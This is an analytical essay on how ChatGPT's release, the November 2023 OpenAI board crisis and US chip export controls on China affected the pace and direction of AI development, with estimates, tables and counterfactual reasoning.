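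The largest increases came in 2025 and 2026, when the companies had far better models to sell and many paying customers, so it would be a mistake to credit a free preview from 2022 with the whole rise of $575 billion. Spending was growing by 77% a year in 2026. At that rate, if the entire boom had started 15 weeks later, the four companies would be spending about $615 billion in 2026 instead of $725 billion. So ChatGPT could be responsible for $110 billion of spending in a single year, eleven times the critic's figure, and still have brought AI forward by only 15 weeks. It could also be responsible for almost none of it if budgets follow the best available model, a possibility Karnofsky raised. We can't tell from the spending figures which is true, but they do show that dollar amounts are a poor way to measure acceleration in an industry that grows this fast.

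ChatGPT probably brought advanced AI forward by between one week and three months, and the lower half of that range seems more likely. Chips and trained engineers were scarce in 2023, and extra money couldn't quickly increase the supply of either.

### Whether an early warning was worth it

People who want AI to advance slowly often consider ChatGPT's release a disaster, but some of them think it may have helped, because it alerted the public and politicians to AI while the systems were still weak. One participant in the argument with Christiano expected sudden changes in art and writing to make ordinary people take AI more seriously and support regulation. He thought Google and Microsoft might support it too, since large companies can bear the cost of rules that hurt their smaller rivals. But the critic thought regulation would be much harder to achieve with Google and Microsoft both racing.

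Public concern rose. The Pew Research Center found that 38% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in December 2022, almost the same as the year before, and 52% were by August 2023. In March 2023 thousands of people signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. That autumn President Biden issued an executive order on AI and the British government held its summit at Bletchley Park. All of this also followed the release of GPT-4, so much of it might have happened a few months later without ChatGPT. The European Union had proposed its AI law in April 2021. On 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT's release, its member governments agreed on a draft that covered general-purpose AI, so they must have written those provisions before the release. ChatGPT made the provisions more prominent and probably stricter.

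For preparing society, the time between a warning and the danger matters more than the date of the warning. Suppose GPT-4 would have set off the same public alarm 15 weeks after ChatGPT did. If ChatGPT also brought AGI forward by one to four weeks, as Christiano guessed, its release added 11 to 14 weeks between the warning and AGI. With the critic's 8–16 weeks, the result ranges from a gain of seven weeks to a loss of one, so the release did harm on this measure only if it brought AGI forward by more than 15 weeks. Someone who cares about how soon AGI arrives, for example because safety research needs years whatever the public thinks, would count every week by which ChatGPT brought AGI forward as a loss.

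The calculation also depends on governments using the time, and the US government mostly hasn't. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. In 2026 his administration abruptly froze Anthropic's most powerful models, and the company had to negotiate their release without established rules, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Hassabis now wants an American-led regulator, and Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) reports that he fears a "race to the bottom" among the leading labs. Three and a half years of public attention had not produced the rules he was asking for, so an extra 15 weeks probably did little good.

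## The OpenAI board crisis of November 2023

On Friday 17 November 2023, almost a year after the release of ChatGPT, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. Within five days he had his job back and three of the four had agreed to leave the board. OpenAI's founders had put a nonprofit in charge so that its directors could overrule investors for safety. No other frontier lab's board had used such a power, so the crisis is the best test so far of whether such control works.

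### The five days

The directors were Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and three outsiders: Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University. Under OpenAI's bylaws, a majority could remove any director in writing, without warning or a formal meeting. Three other directors had left earlier in 2023, and OpenAI had not replaced them. Removing Altman would have taken five votes on a board of nine, but with six directors it took only four, the number that Sutskever and the three outsiders had together.

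The board told Altman on a video call that he was fired, minutes before announcing publicly that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. It also removed Brockman as chairman. He and three senior researchers resigned that evening. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive.

Several investors spent the weekend trying to bring Altman back. One of them, Thrive Capital, had been about to lead a purchase of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, roughly three times its value at the start of the year. The sale was now in doubt. On Sunday night the directors appointed Emmett Shear as interim chief executive. Shear, a former head of the video-streaming site Twitch, had argued publicly that AI development should be much slower. Within hours Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, announced that Altman and Brockman would run a new research group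 at Microsoft.

On Monday OpenAI's employees published a letter threatening to join Altman and Brockman at Microsoft unless the board resigned. Eventually 745 of the 770 employees signed it, including Sutskever. Hetzner and Ivanova (2023), in *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman*, reported that he deeply regretted his part in the firing. Late on Tuesday Altman and the board agreed that he would return. D'Angelo stayed on the board and was joined by Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, and Lawrence Summers, a former US treasury secretary. Altman and Brockman gave up their seats, and Altman accepted an investigation by an outside law firm.

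### Why the directors acted

Press reports that week linked the firing to Q*, an OpenAI project on mathematical reasoning that had supposedly alarmed some researchers. The directors have since given a different reason, mostly under oath in the lawsuit that Elon Musk lost in 2026. According to a live blog of the trial by Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026), Toner testified that the cause was a pattern of behaviour, including problems with honesty, rather than any single act.

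Sutskever had thought about removing Altman for at least a year. He prepared a 52-page file of evidence at the directors' request (Reuters, *Gathered proof of Altman's dishonesty for a year*). In an October 2025 deposition, he said most of the screenshots in it had come from Murati. She testified that Altman had falsely told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*). Toner had already complained in a 2024 interview that the board learned about ChatGPT from Twitter (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). McCauley told the court that the directors doubted they could trust what Altman told them (The Mendocino Voice, 2026).

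All of these witnesses had fallen out with Altman, but they worked in different roles and described similar conduct. Altman testified that he had not been trying to deceive the board, according to California Insider. In March 2024 the law firm concluded that the directors had acted because of a breakdown in trust, not fears about product safety, and that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". OpenAI never published the full findings.

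The dispute was about whether the board could supervise Altman, and only indirectly about how fast OpenAI should develop AI. The effects of the crisis depend on which alternative we compare with what happened. The directors could have prepared an explanation and won over the staff, held out while most employees left for Microsoft, merged OpenAI with Anthropic, or never dismissed Altman.

### If the directors had explained themselves

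The directors told the staff and Microsoft almost none of what they knew. Nadella testified that he had no warning and couldn't get a clear answer afterwards. He called the board's handling of the matter "amateur city" and suspected jealousy, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*.

The board could have had a better plan with only a small change to history. The directors could have waited for the share sale to close, briefed Nadella, made sure Murati would defend the decision, and given the staff a summary of Sutskever's file. Toner has said they kept quiet because Altman would have done everything he could to stop them if he had found out. But secrecy also left them without allies. The law firm criticized them for acting in a hurry, without a full inquiry or a chance for Altman to respond.

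Losing Murati's support hurt the directors most. McCauley testified that Murati got cold feet after the staff revolted, according to Vocolife's *OpenAI Chaos*, an automated summary of a news article. Murati testified that the directors "had not followed a process that could be trusted", as Robertson and colleagues noted. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026) reports that she had pressed them for a fuller justification. Both explanations may be true. A better statement on Friday might have kept her support if the directors' silence changed her mind, but might not have if the revolt did.

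A better explanation from the board might not have persuaded employees to accept Altman's firing. Murati had supplied much of the evidence, so she already knew what an explanation would have contained, and she still wanted him back. Hundreds of employees had never experienced the conduct she described and were about to sell shares at a very high price, so they would probably have been harder to convince.

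If Altman's firing had lasted, it would probably have changed the pace of AI very little. OpenAI would still have needed Microsoft's money and would have faced competition from Google's Gemini in December 2023 and Anthropic's Claude 3 the following March, so a new chief executive could not have slowed down much without losing customers. Altman would presumably have started a rival company, which he was already discussing with investors the weekend after he was fired. The firing might therefore have intensified competition, as the departure of Anthropic's founders had.

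The effect on AI's direction could have been large. Investors and executives at every lab with an unusual governance structure would have learned that its board could remove a popular founder and survive. The directors would also have kept their votes on OpenAI's later conversion into a more ordinary company. It is less clear whether OpenAI would have released products more cautiously, since Murati had helped lead the development of ChatGPT.

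### If the staff had moved to Microsoft

Microsoft was ready to hire all of OpenAI's staff. Nadella testified that he had his lawyers draw up papers for a new subsidiary by 18 November, the day after the firing, according to Luciano-Adams (2026), in *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*. He wanted to keep the group from starting its own company or joining Google or Musk's xAI. The expected cost was almost $25 billion according to the American Bazaar, and up to $29 billion according to Atkins (2026), in *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman*. Either sum averages more than $30 million for each of 770 people, although employees' stakes in OpenAI were far from equal.

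Nadella and Toner disagree about the effect of Microsoft's offer of jobs. He says he made it because employees were already planning to leave. She says it "changed the calculus" by making their threats to leave much more credible and giving Altman more leverage to demand his job back. The dates fit both accounts. Brockman and the three researchers resigned on Friday night, before the offer. The mass letter came on Monday, after the offer, and its signers cited Microsoft's assurance that it had jobs for all of them.

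The offer also undermined the directors' last argument for holding out. Sutskever recalled that when executives warned that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, Toner answered that this could be consistent with its mission. A charity that exists to make AI safe might reasonably prefer closing to building something dangerous. But if the same researchers could continue their work at Microsoft the next week, closing OpenAI would only remove the nonprofit's control over that work.

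Moving to Microsoft would have delayed OpenAI's next models, plausibly by one to six months. Anthropic's founders took more than a year to train their first chatbot after leaving OpenAI, but they had to raise money and write new software. Researchers who went to Microsoft would have had its computers, where OpenAI's models already ran, and Microsoft had broad rights to use OpenAI's technology. The delay could have been longer if many people had gone to other companies instead. Several employees told Business Insider the following month that most of the staff didn't really want to work for Microsoft.

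A smaller case from four months later suggests such moves can be slow to produce results. In March 2024 Microsoft hired Mustafa Suleyman and most of the staff of his start-up, Inflection. Microsoft did not show a large general-purpose model trained by his group until August 2025. The comparison is weak, though, because Microsoft could use OpenAI's models in the meantime and had little reason to hurry.

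The direction of AI would have changed more than its pace. The directors' attempt to restrain their chief executive would have moved the people who built GPT-4 to Microsoft, one of the world's largest listed companies, with no cap on profits and no nonprofit above it. OpenAI would have kept ChatGPT's name and users under Shear, who wanted AI to slow down, but it would have had too few engineers to compete for long.

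### If OpenAI had merged with Anthropic

That same weekend, the directors talked to Anthropic about a merger in which Dario Amodei would have led the combined company. The witnesses agree that the talks ended quickly but disagree about who wanted a merger.

Sutskever said in his deposition that he didn't know whether Toner or Anthropic had first approached the other about a merger. He recalled that the other directors were much keener on the idea than he was, and that Toner was the keenest. Marketing AI Institute reports that Toner disputed his account on social media after the deposition became public. AIChief's *OpenAI Board Eyed Anthropic Merger During "The Blip"* repeats The Verge's report that Toner said at the trial she had seen Amodei's leadership as "an option worth considering among our set of difficult options". Sutskever told the jury he was "not excited" by the idea of merging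 with anyone.

Palazzolo wrote the earliest account during the crisis, in *Anthropic Goes It Alone*, so it doesn't rely on two-year-old memories. She reported that the directors had raised a merger as part of trying to persuade Amodei to replace Altman, and that Amodei was one of four executives they approached. Two others had reportedly refused the job. Her account fits Toner's description of a board running out of options better than it fits a plan to hand OpenAI to its rival, but it doesn't establish how enthusiastic each director was.

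The proposed merger with Anthropic resembled a promise in OpenAI's 2018 charter to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first, and to help it instead. Drew reports in *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition* that, according to Sutskever, Anthropic was excited at first but then raised practical obstacles. Google and Amazon had invested in Anthropic and Microsoft in OpenAI, so a merger would have needed the cooperation of three competing companies and probably the approval of competition authorities.

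Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026) opens by suggesting that generative AI might have boomed less quickly without the two companies' rivalry. If so, a merger might have slowed the field by removing a competitor, but only if OpenAI's staff had accepted it. Nearly all of them were about to threaten to leave if Altman didn't return, and they are unlikely to have stayed to work for the head of a rival. If most had gone to Microsoft, the field would have had as many leading competitors as before. The merger would mainly have changed the field's direction, since Amodei would have gained control of the world's most popular chatbot. Of the four alternatives, this one requires by far the most changes to what happened.

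### Whether any board could have won

A structural explanation of the board's defeat is that the directors had the legal right to fire Altman but controlled nothing OpenAI needed to operate. Microsoft supplied the computers and most of the money, and much of its latest $10 billion investment was still to come, partly as computing time. The researchers could resign at any time, and investors would fund whatever Altman did next. Sutskever told the judge at Musk's trial that "if there is no funding, there is no big computer". On this view, even a wiser board with a better case would have lost, though perhaps a few weeks later.

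The outcome can also be read as depending more on the details of that weekend. The directors' statement was so vague that people could imagine their own reasons for the firing. Sutskever, the only one of the four whom most researchers knew and respected, changed sides on the third day. Mint's *Ilya Sutskever makes bombshell revelation on OpenAI-Anthropic merger* reports that he called signing the letter a "Hail Mary" to save the company. He also testified that he had avoided the internet for most of the weekend and didn't at first know about Microsoft's plan. The pending share sale gave employees an urgent financial reason to want the old arrangement back.

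A simple model shows how both readings could be partly right. Suppose 10% of the employees would follow Altman anywhere, 10% would stay whatever happened, and the other 80% would leave only if they expected at least half of their colleagues to go. If that 80% expect most colleagues to stay, only 10% of employees leave and the company survives. If they expect most to go, 90% leave. Either outcome is possible with the same people and contracts, so a convincing statement or a loyal interim chief executive could decide the outcome by changing what employees expect.

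Microsoft's offer made leaving less risky, so employees needed to expect fewer colleagues to leave before they would go too. If the threshold for the 80% was a tenth of their colleagues, Altman's most devoted followers were enough to start the exodus, and collapse was the only possible outcome. In this model, the structural reading is that the threshold was already that low before Microsoft made its offer.

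Better evidence could show whether a better explanation from the board would have changed the outcome. The most useful evidence would be dated messages and signatures from Friday night to Sunday, before employees knew that Microsoft would hire them. Records from Thrive could show whether it would have completed the share sale under a different chief executive, and Microsoft's records could show whether it would have kept supplying OpenAI under Shear. If most employees had committed to leaving before Microsoft's offer, and both investors had decided to withdraw, a better explanation would have made little difference.

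Uber's largest investors forced out its founder, Travis Kalanick, in 2017. More than a thousand employees signed a petition for his return, but he did not come back as chief executive. A popular founder can evidently lose if the company's investors want him gone. OpenAI's directors might have kept Altman out if they had won Nadella over first, but Nadella would probably have asked for a say in who replaced Altman. The structural reading therefore seems right in holding that the board could not have prevailed against OpenAI's main investor, though Microsoft's quick support for Altman was not inevitable.

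### What the crisis caused

If any one of the four directors had voted differently, Altman would have kept his job without interruption. This is the smallest of all the possible changes to history, and it came close to happening. In October 2023, Altman was trying to remove Toner from the board over a paper in which she had praised Anthropic's caution, and Sutskever testified that he had supported her removal at least at one point.

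Over the next year several of OpenAI's best-known people left.

| Person | Role at OpenAI | Left | Next employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilya Sutskever | Chief scientist | May 2024 | Safe Superintelligence, which he co-founded |
| Jan Leike | Co-head of the Superalignment team | May 2024 | Anthropic |
| John Schulman | Co-founder working on alignment | August 2024 | Anthropic |
| Mira Murati | Chief technology officer | September 2024 | Thinking Machines Lab, which she co-founded |

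The crisis very probably hastened Sutskever's exit, since he had voted to fire Altman and would then have had to work for him. But Sutskever might well have left anyway, because Altman had already reduced Sutskever's role in October 2023, and Sutskever had for a year wanted Altman gone.

Leike's case is different. He called for the board to resign during the crisis, and when he left, he complained that safety had taken second place to products. He also said that his Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems smarter than people, had struggled to get computing time. OpenAI had promised the team a fifth of its computing power in July 2023. It closed the team after Sutskever and Leike left, and later in 2024 it also dissolved a team that studied how to prepare for AGI. Rosie Campbell, who worked on that team, testified that the company had become more focused on products over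 her years there. She also worried that the new directors had less experience of safety than the old ones. Her testimony suggests that the firing did not start the shift toward products but did leave the board with less experience of safety.

Murati stayed for ten months after Altman's return and testified that her problems with him continued. Investors put $1 billion into Safe Superintelligence in 2024 and $2 billion into Thinking Machines Lab in 2025. Neither company had released a frontier model of its own by the end of 2025, so their effect on the pace of AI up to then was probably small, but they spread OpenAI's expertise among more companies.

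OpenAI's most important research of the following year began before the crisis. It led to o1, a model released in September 2024 and trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. In May 2023, OpenAI researchers including Sutskever and Leike had published a method for training one model to check each step of another's mathematical solutions. That July, OpenAI hired Noam Brown, who had built champion poker programs and said he wanted to bring the benefits of longer thinking from games to AI in general. Jakub Pachocki and Szymon Sidor, who had also worked on this line of research, were among the researchers who resigned in protest on the first night of the crisis. They returned with Altman, and Pachocki later replaced Sutskever as chief scientist.

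Other developers were also working toward reasoning models. The Chinese company DeepSeek described a reinforcement-learning method for mathematical reasoning in February 2024, seven months before OpenAI released o1, and used it in its own reasoning model, R1, in January 2025. So even if the crisis had broken up OpenAI, it would probably have delayed reasoning models by months rather than years. The clearest delay the crisis did cause was much less important. OpenAI's store for customized versions of ChatGPT, planned for November 2023, opened in January 2024.

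The crisis had a larger effect on who governed OpenAI. Altman and other insiders asked Nadella for his views on new directors. GeekWire reports that he objected to two candidates because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors, and that the board later appointed one of the people he suggested. He says the board was free to ignore him, but he also testified that he proposed mostly business leaders because he "didn't think the challenge was safety". The directors most willing to overrule investors had lost their seats after firing Altman, and their successors had seen this happen.

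The limits on OpenAI investors' profits were already very loose before the crisis, which weakens the case for blaming the crisis for the October 2025 conversion that removed them. According to Luciano-Adams, the terms of January 2023, ten months before the firing, let Microsoft earn $92 billion on its $13 billion investment, and this ceiling was to rise by 20% a year from 2025, which would double it within four years. All the investors' ceilings together came to $275 billion. The nonprofit was entitled to about $6 billion of that, and to whatever was left after everyone had reached their ceilings.

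Investors also wanted a conversion. Those who put in $6.6 billion in October 2024 could ask for their money back if OpenAI didn't convert within two years, and SoftBank made part of its 2025 investment depend on it. Any chief executive who wanted to stay at the frontier would have found the conversion hard to refuse. The old directors might have demanded more for the nonprofit, but Altman was already trying to change the board's membership before they fired him, so they might not have still been on the board to vote on it.

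Outside pressure did affect the terms of OpenAI's restructuring. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to take control of the business away from the nonprofit. It dropped that part of the plan in May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. After the restructuring, the nonprofit held a 26% stake and Microsoft 27%, according to The Next Web. The nonprofit still appoints the company's directors, but all except one of the nonprofit's own directors also sit on the company's board. The exception, Zico Kolter, chairs the committee that oversees safety.

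## US chip export controls since October 2022

On 7 October 2022, nearly eight weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the US Department of Commerce barred companies from selling the most powerful American AI chips to China. The government had leverage over Chinese AI because American companies designed nearly all the best AI chips, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made most of them with American and Dutch machines.

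In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a Council on Foreign Relations analysis, McGuire (2025) describes the aim of the controls as keeping the American lead in AI as large as possible. An advanced model needs enormous numbers of chips working together, so a country that can't get enough of them should fall behind. The US government could instead have left chip sales alone and relied on its earlier restrictions on chipmaking machines, or written a ban with fewer gaps.

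### From lithography machines to memory chips

The earliest restriction may have been the most important. Chipmakers print the finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. In 2019, under pressure from the first Trump administration, the Dutch government withheld permission for ASML to ship one to SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer. SMIC still had older machines, but these have to expose the same layer several times to print fine detail, which is slower and causes more defects. In 2020 the United States also barred TSMC from making chips for Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips.

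The October 2022 rule banned a chip only if it reached both a limit on total processing performance and a limit on interconnect speed. Total processing performance is the number of operations a chip can do each second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. Interconnect speed is how quickly a chip exchanges data with other chips.

| Chip | Processing performance (limit 4,800) | Interconnect, gigabytes per second (limit 600) | Legal to sell to China under the 2022 rule |
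|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | No |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | Yes |
| H100 | 15,832 | 900 | No |
| H800 | 15,832 | 400 | Yes |

Nvidia created the A800 and H800 for Chinese customers. *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains how. American officials had expected Chinese customers to fall back on a much weaker chip from 2017, and assumed that Nvidia would need years to design a new one. They didn't realize that Nvidia builds electrical fuses into its chips so that it can switch off faulty parts after manufacture. Nvidia turned the A100 into the A800 by blowing some of these fuses, which slowed the chip's interconnect. The H800 needed only minor re-engineering.

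Former officials told CSIS that the government understood the problem by December 2022, but it didn't revise the rule until October 2023. Nvidia sold more than $9 billion of products to China in the intervening year, although not all of them were for AI. A very small change to the original rule, banning every chip that exceeded the processing limit, would have made the H800 illegal from the start and prevented the AI chip sales.

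The 2023 revision dropped the interconnect test and banned both chips. Nvidia then designed the H20, which has about 15% of the H100's processing performance but fast memory, so it is poor for training models and fairly good for running them. In December 2024 the United States restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of memory chips that sit beside a processor and supply it with data. Without this memory, Huawei could make processors but could not finish enough AI chips.

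### The reversals of 2025 and 2026

In April 2025 the second Trump administration began requiring a licence for the H20, which in practice stopped its sale. By then, China had imported almost $18 billion of H20s. The administration agreed in July to allow sales again. The Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank, notes that Chinese regulators then banned companies from buying the chip, ostensibly to promote Chinese alternatives.

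In December 2025 President Trump went further and allowed sales of the H200, which has over six times the H20's processing performance. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions set in January. Shipments to China could not exceed half the number sold to American customers for use in the United States, an independent US laboratory had to test the chips, and the government would collect a 25% tariff on them. According to The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback*, Nvidia had asked Alibaba and ByteDance to comment on the proposed conditions and passed their views to American officials. By the end of May 2026 the administration had approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for export to China. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites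 three people who said that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge, had pressed his staff to speed up approvals.

In July Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of these chips had arrived in mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). Beijing now also required import licences. In August, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that ByteDance and Tencent would get their first deliveries but would have to keep most of their US allowance outside the mainland.

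By November several large Chinese companies had received about 10,000 H200s each, and around 600,000 were reportedly waiting in Hong Kong for Beijing's permission. The 600,000 figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's reported sales of the H200 and related chips to China, which were $2.4 billion in the quarter that ended on 25 October. At $25,000 a chip, a typical price for the similar H100, that would buy fewer than 100,000.

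The US tightened its controls again on 19 November 2026, when a new rule took effect for data centres outside China that rent computing to Chinese companies. They need a licence to provide more than a set amount, which The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) equates to about 750 H100s. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) says operators already above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence, which gives them until mid-February 2027. The rule also requires licences for exporting advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts the recommendation systems used by shops and social media.

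Nvidia had announced two days earlier that it was no longer shipping the licensed chips to China. It gave no reason, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. Jensen Huang, its chief executive, had been the leading advocate of sales to China and had a close relationship with Trump. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) calls the rule "long-awaited", so officials must have been preparing it for some time.

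In early December 2026, Nvidia can still legally sell the H200 to China with a licence, but it isn't shipping any. Its newer chips remain banned.

### What got past the controls

Smuggling became worthwhile only after the 2023 revision banned the A800 and H800, which had been good enough that hardly anyone wanted to smuggle chips in bulk. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought in computing power equal to 660,000 H100s, about a third of China's total. The 90% interval is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

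Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing, estimated this number in two ways. It added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists had described as diverted or missing, equal to almost 300,000 H100s, and then adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling. It also multiplied the number of dealers in China's grey market by the number of chips each seemed to sell. These methods gave central estimates of about 530,000 and 700,000. Some of the same cases appear in both calculations, so the agreement between them is weaker evidence than it seems. Epoch also had to guess what share of smuggling is detected, and chose 25%, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud.

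China's customs records show $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia's show only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. In the largest criminal case, prosecutors accuse employees of the American server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of servers. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by late 2025, but when Nvidia counted Megaspeed's equipment, it found about 86,000. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. The Commerce Department put it on a trade blacklist on 23 November (Revell, 2026, *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal*).

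Chinese companies could also rent Nvidia chips abroad without breaking American rules. Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI* traces this to May 2025, when the Trump administration shelved a Biden-era regulation. Chinese technology companies now lease about 65% of the data centre capacity in the Malaysian state of Johor, according to The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology* (2026).

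In October 2026 the Institute for Progress estimated that rented computing made up 24% of the computing China used and smuggled chips another 22%, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. shuts China's back door to Nvidia chips*. The 22% is compatible with Epoch AI's estimate of a third, which counted only chips inside China. Excluding rented computing raises the institute's figure for smuggled chips to 29%.

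Huawei also got around the controls by obtaining dies from TSMC, which illicitly made nearly three million for it in 2023 and 2024, according to McGuire. A die is the piece of silicon that does the computing, and Huawei's best AI chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, uses two, so the TSMC dies were enough for nearly 1.5 million of these chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei produced only 800,000 AI chips in 2025, which means all of them could have contained TSMC dies. When engineers took a 910C apart, they found dies from TSMC and memory from the Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix. Huawei had stockpiled Samsung memory before the December 2024 restriction.

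These gaps mean that China's progress is poor evidence of what a well-enforced policy would have done. Critics can fairly say that the controls failed to keep advanced chips out of China, but this doesn't show that the chips are unnecessary, since Chinese companies went to great trouble and expense to get them.

### How far behind China is

China has fallen much further behind in chips than in models. Estimates of its output vary, but all of them are low.

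| Source | Comparison | Huawei's share |
|---|---|---|
| McGuire, expected production | Nvidia's output, 2025 | Under 3% |
| McGuire, very high production | Nvidia's output, 2026 | 4% |
| Epoch AI | Nvidia's output, 2026 | Under 4% |
| Epoch AI, Chinese-made memory only | Nvidia's output, through 2028 | About 1% |
| Institute for Progress | All US output, 2026 | 1–2% |

The last estimate comes from testimony by David Feith, a former US official. Forecasts can also underestimate Huawei. In December 2025, McGuire used 800,000 chips as a deliberately extreme assumption for Huawei's output that year. This was double the highest public estimate, but Epoch AI has since arrived at the same number. However, much of that output depended on foreign parts, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its stockpile in 2026.

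Huawei's chips are also much weaker than Nvidia's. The Ascend 950, its flagship for 2026, does about half as many calculations per second as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. SMIC's best production process fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, while the TSMC process for Nvidia's newest chips fits 224 million. The main reason is that China lacks the necessary lithography machines, and Epoch AI doubts that it will make its own before 2030.

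Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, counting the chips China makes itself. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts China's share slightly higher, at about an eighth, because it includes computing that Chinese companies rent abroad. The gap between the two countries is clearest at the largest sites. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre.

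Chinese models are only months behind American ones. CSIS considered the models DeepSeek had released by January 2025 broadly comparable to the best American models of mid-2024. One of its examples, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had come out 7 months before DeepSeek's R1. In January 2026, Epoch estimated that Chinese models had lagged by an average of 7 months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14.

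A simple calculation roughly matches the seven-month lag of a country with a seventh of the computing. CSIS cites estimates that the computing available for AI grows 4.6-fold each year and that better methods add a further threefold improvement, for a combined 13.8-fold. If a developer has 1/*f* of its rival's computing, and both improve by a factor of *g* each year, it reaches the same level ln *f* / ln *g* years later. With *f* = 7 and *g* = 13.8, the lag is about nine months.

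| Computing available | Delay if computing and methods both improve | Delay if only computing grows |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 3 months | 5 months |
| Two-fifths | 4 months | 7 months |
| One-seventh | 9 months | 15 months |

Everyone is improving so quickly that even a large disadvantage in computing puts a country only a short time behind. The calculation assumes that a country's share of computing reflects what its best lab can use, which is only roughly true. Chinese labs can also catch up sooner by learning from American models. US congressional investigators have accused DeepSeek of extracting capabilities from those models.

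The controls account for only part of the lag, because China would have had less computing than the United States even without them. Before the controls, Nvidia earned 20–25% of its revenue in China. If China had the same share of the world's AI computing, it would have roughly twice what it has now, so the controls as enforced may have delayed Chinese models by three to five months. Stopping all smuggling and all rental of foreign computing would have removed another 46% of China's computing and, by the same calculation, added another three to five months to the delay.

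These figures are probably somewhat too high. Nvidia's revenue in China included chips for video games, and Chinese companies might not have been able to afford a fifth of the much larger supply of 2026. American cloud companies spend seven times as much on AI data centres as their Chinese competitors. McGuire attributes this mainly to the lack of chips, but the six leading Chinese AI firms earn only about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. If customers in China won't pay much for AI, Chinese companies would have had trouble buying chips even without the export controls.

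The most advanced models have been American throughout, so the controls did little to slow AI as a whole. They may have sped it up slightly, because Nvidia has often been unable to meet demand and many of the chips that China couldn't buy went to American customers instead. If those customers would have had 62% of the world's computing power without the controls, rather than 72%, the extra chips brought their models forward by three to five weeks.

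### The claim that China would already lead

Some analysts at CSIS argue that China might already be ahead in AI without US chip restrictions. They point to China's patents, research papers and spending before 2022. McGuire makes the compatible argument that China already equals or surpasses the United States in data, talent, algorithms, applications and electricity, leaving chips as the only clear American advantage.

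Patents and papers are weak evidence for this claim. Chinese governments long subsidized patent applications, so the number of patents partly reflects the subsidies. Papers are better evidence of talent, but a company can publish a discovery without acting on it, as Baidu did with its power laws. Baidu could legally buy the best American chips throughout the years it was falling behind OpenAI.

China's spending before 2022 is similarly weak evidence that it would have overtaken the United States without the controls. Much of the venture funding China attracted in 2017 went to companies working on face recognition and other computer vision. Neither the money nor the research gave China a lead in language models while chips were unrestricted. Anyone making the claim needs to explain why this would have changed after October 2022, when American companies were increasing their spending much faster.

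DeepSeek is the best candidate for such a reason, because it was founded in 2023 and a record that ends in 2022 leaves out the most capable Chinese lab of the following years. With more chips, DeepSeek might have matched the leading American models for a while. But on the estimates above, removing the controls would have closed perhaps half of a seven-month gap.

### Whether scarcity made Chinese models more efficient

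Critics often argue that the controls backfired by forcing Chinese developers to use limited computing power more efficiently. John Villasenor made this case for the Brookings Institution in January 2025, after DeepSeek's R1 caused a sensation and Nvidia lost more than $600 billion in market value in a day. DeepSeek had reported that training V3, the model on which it built R1, took 2.788 million H800 GPU-hours, worth about $5.6 million at $2 an hour.

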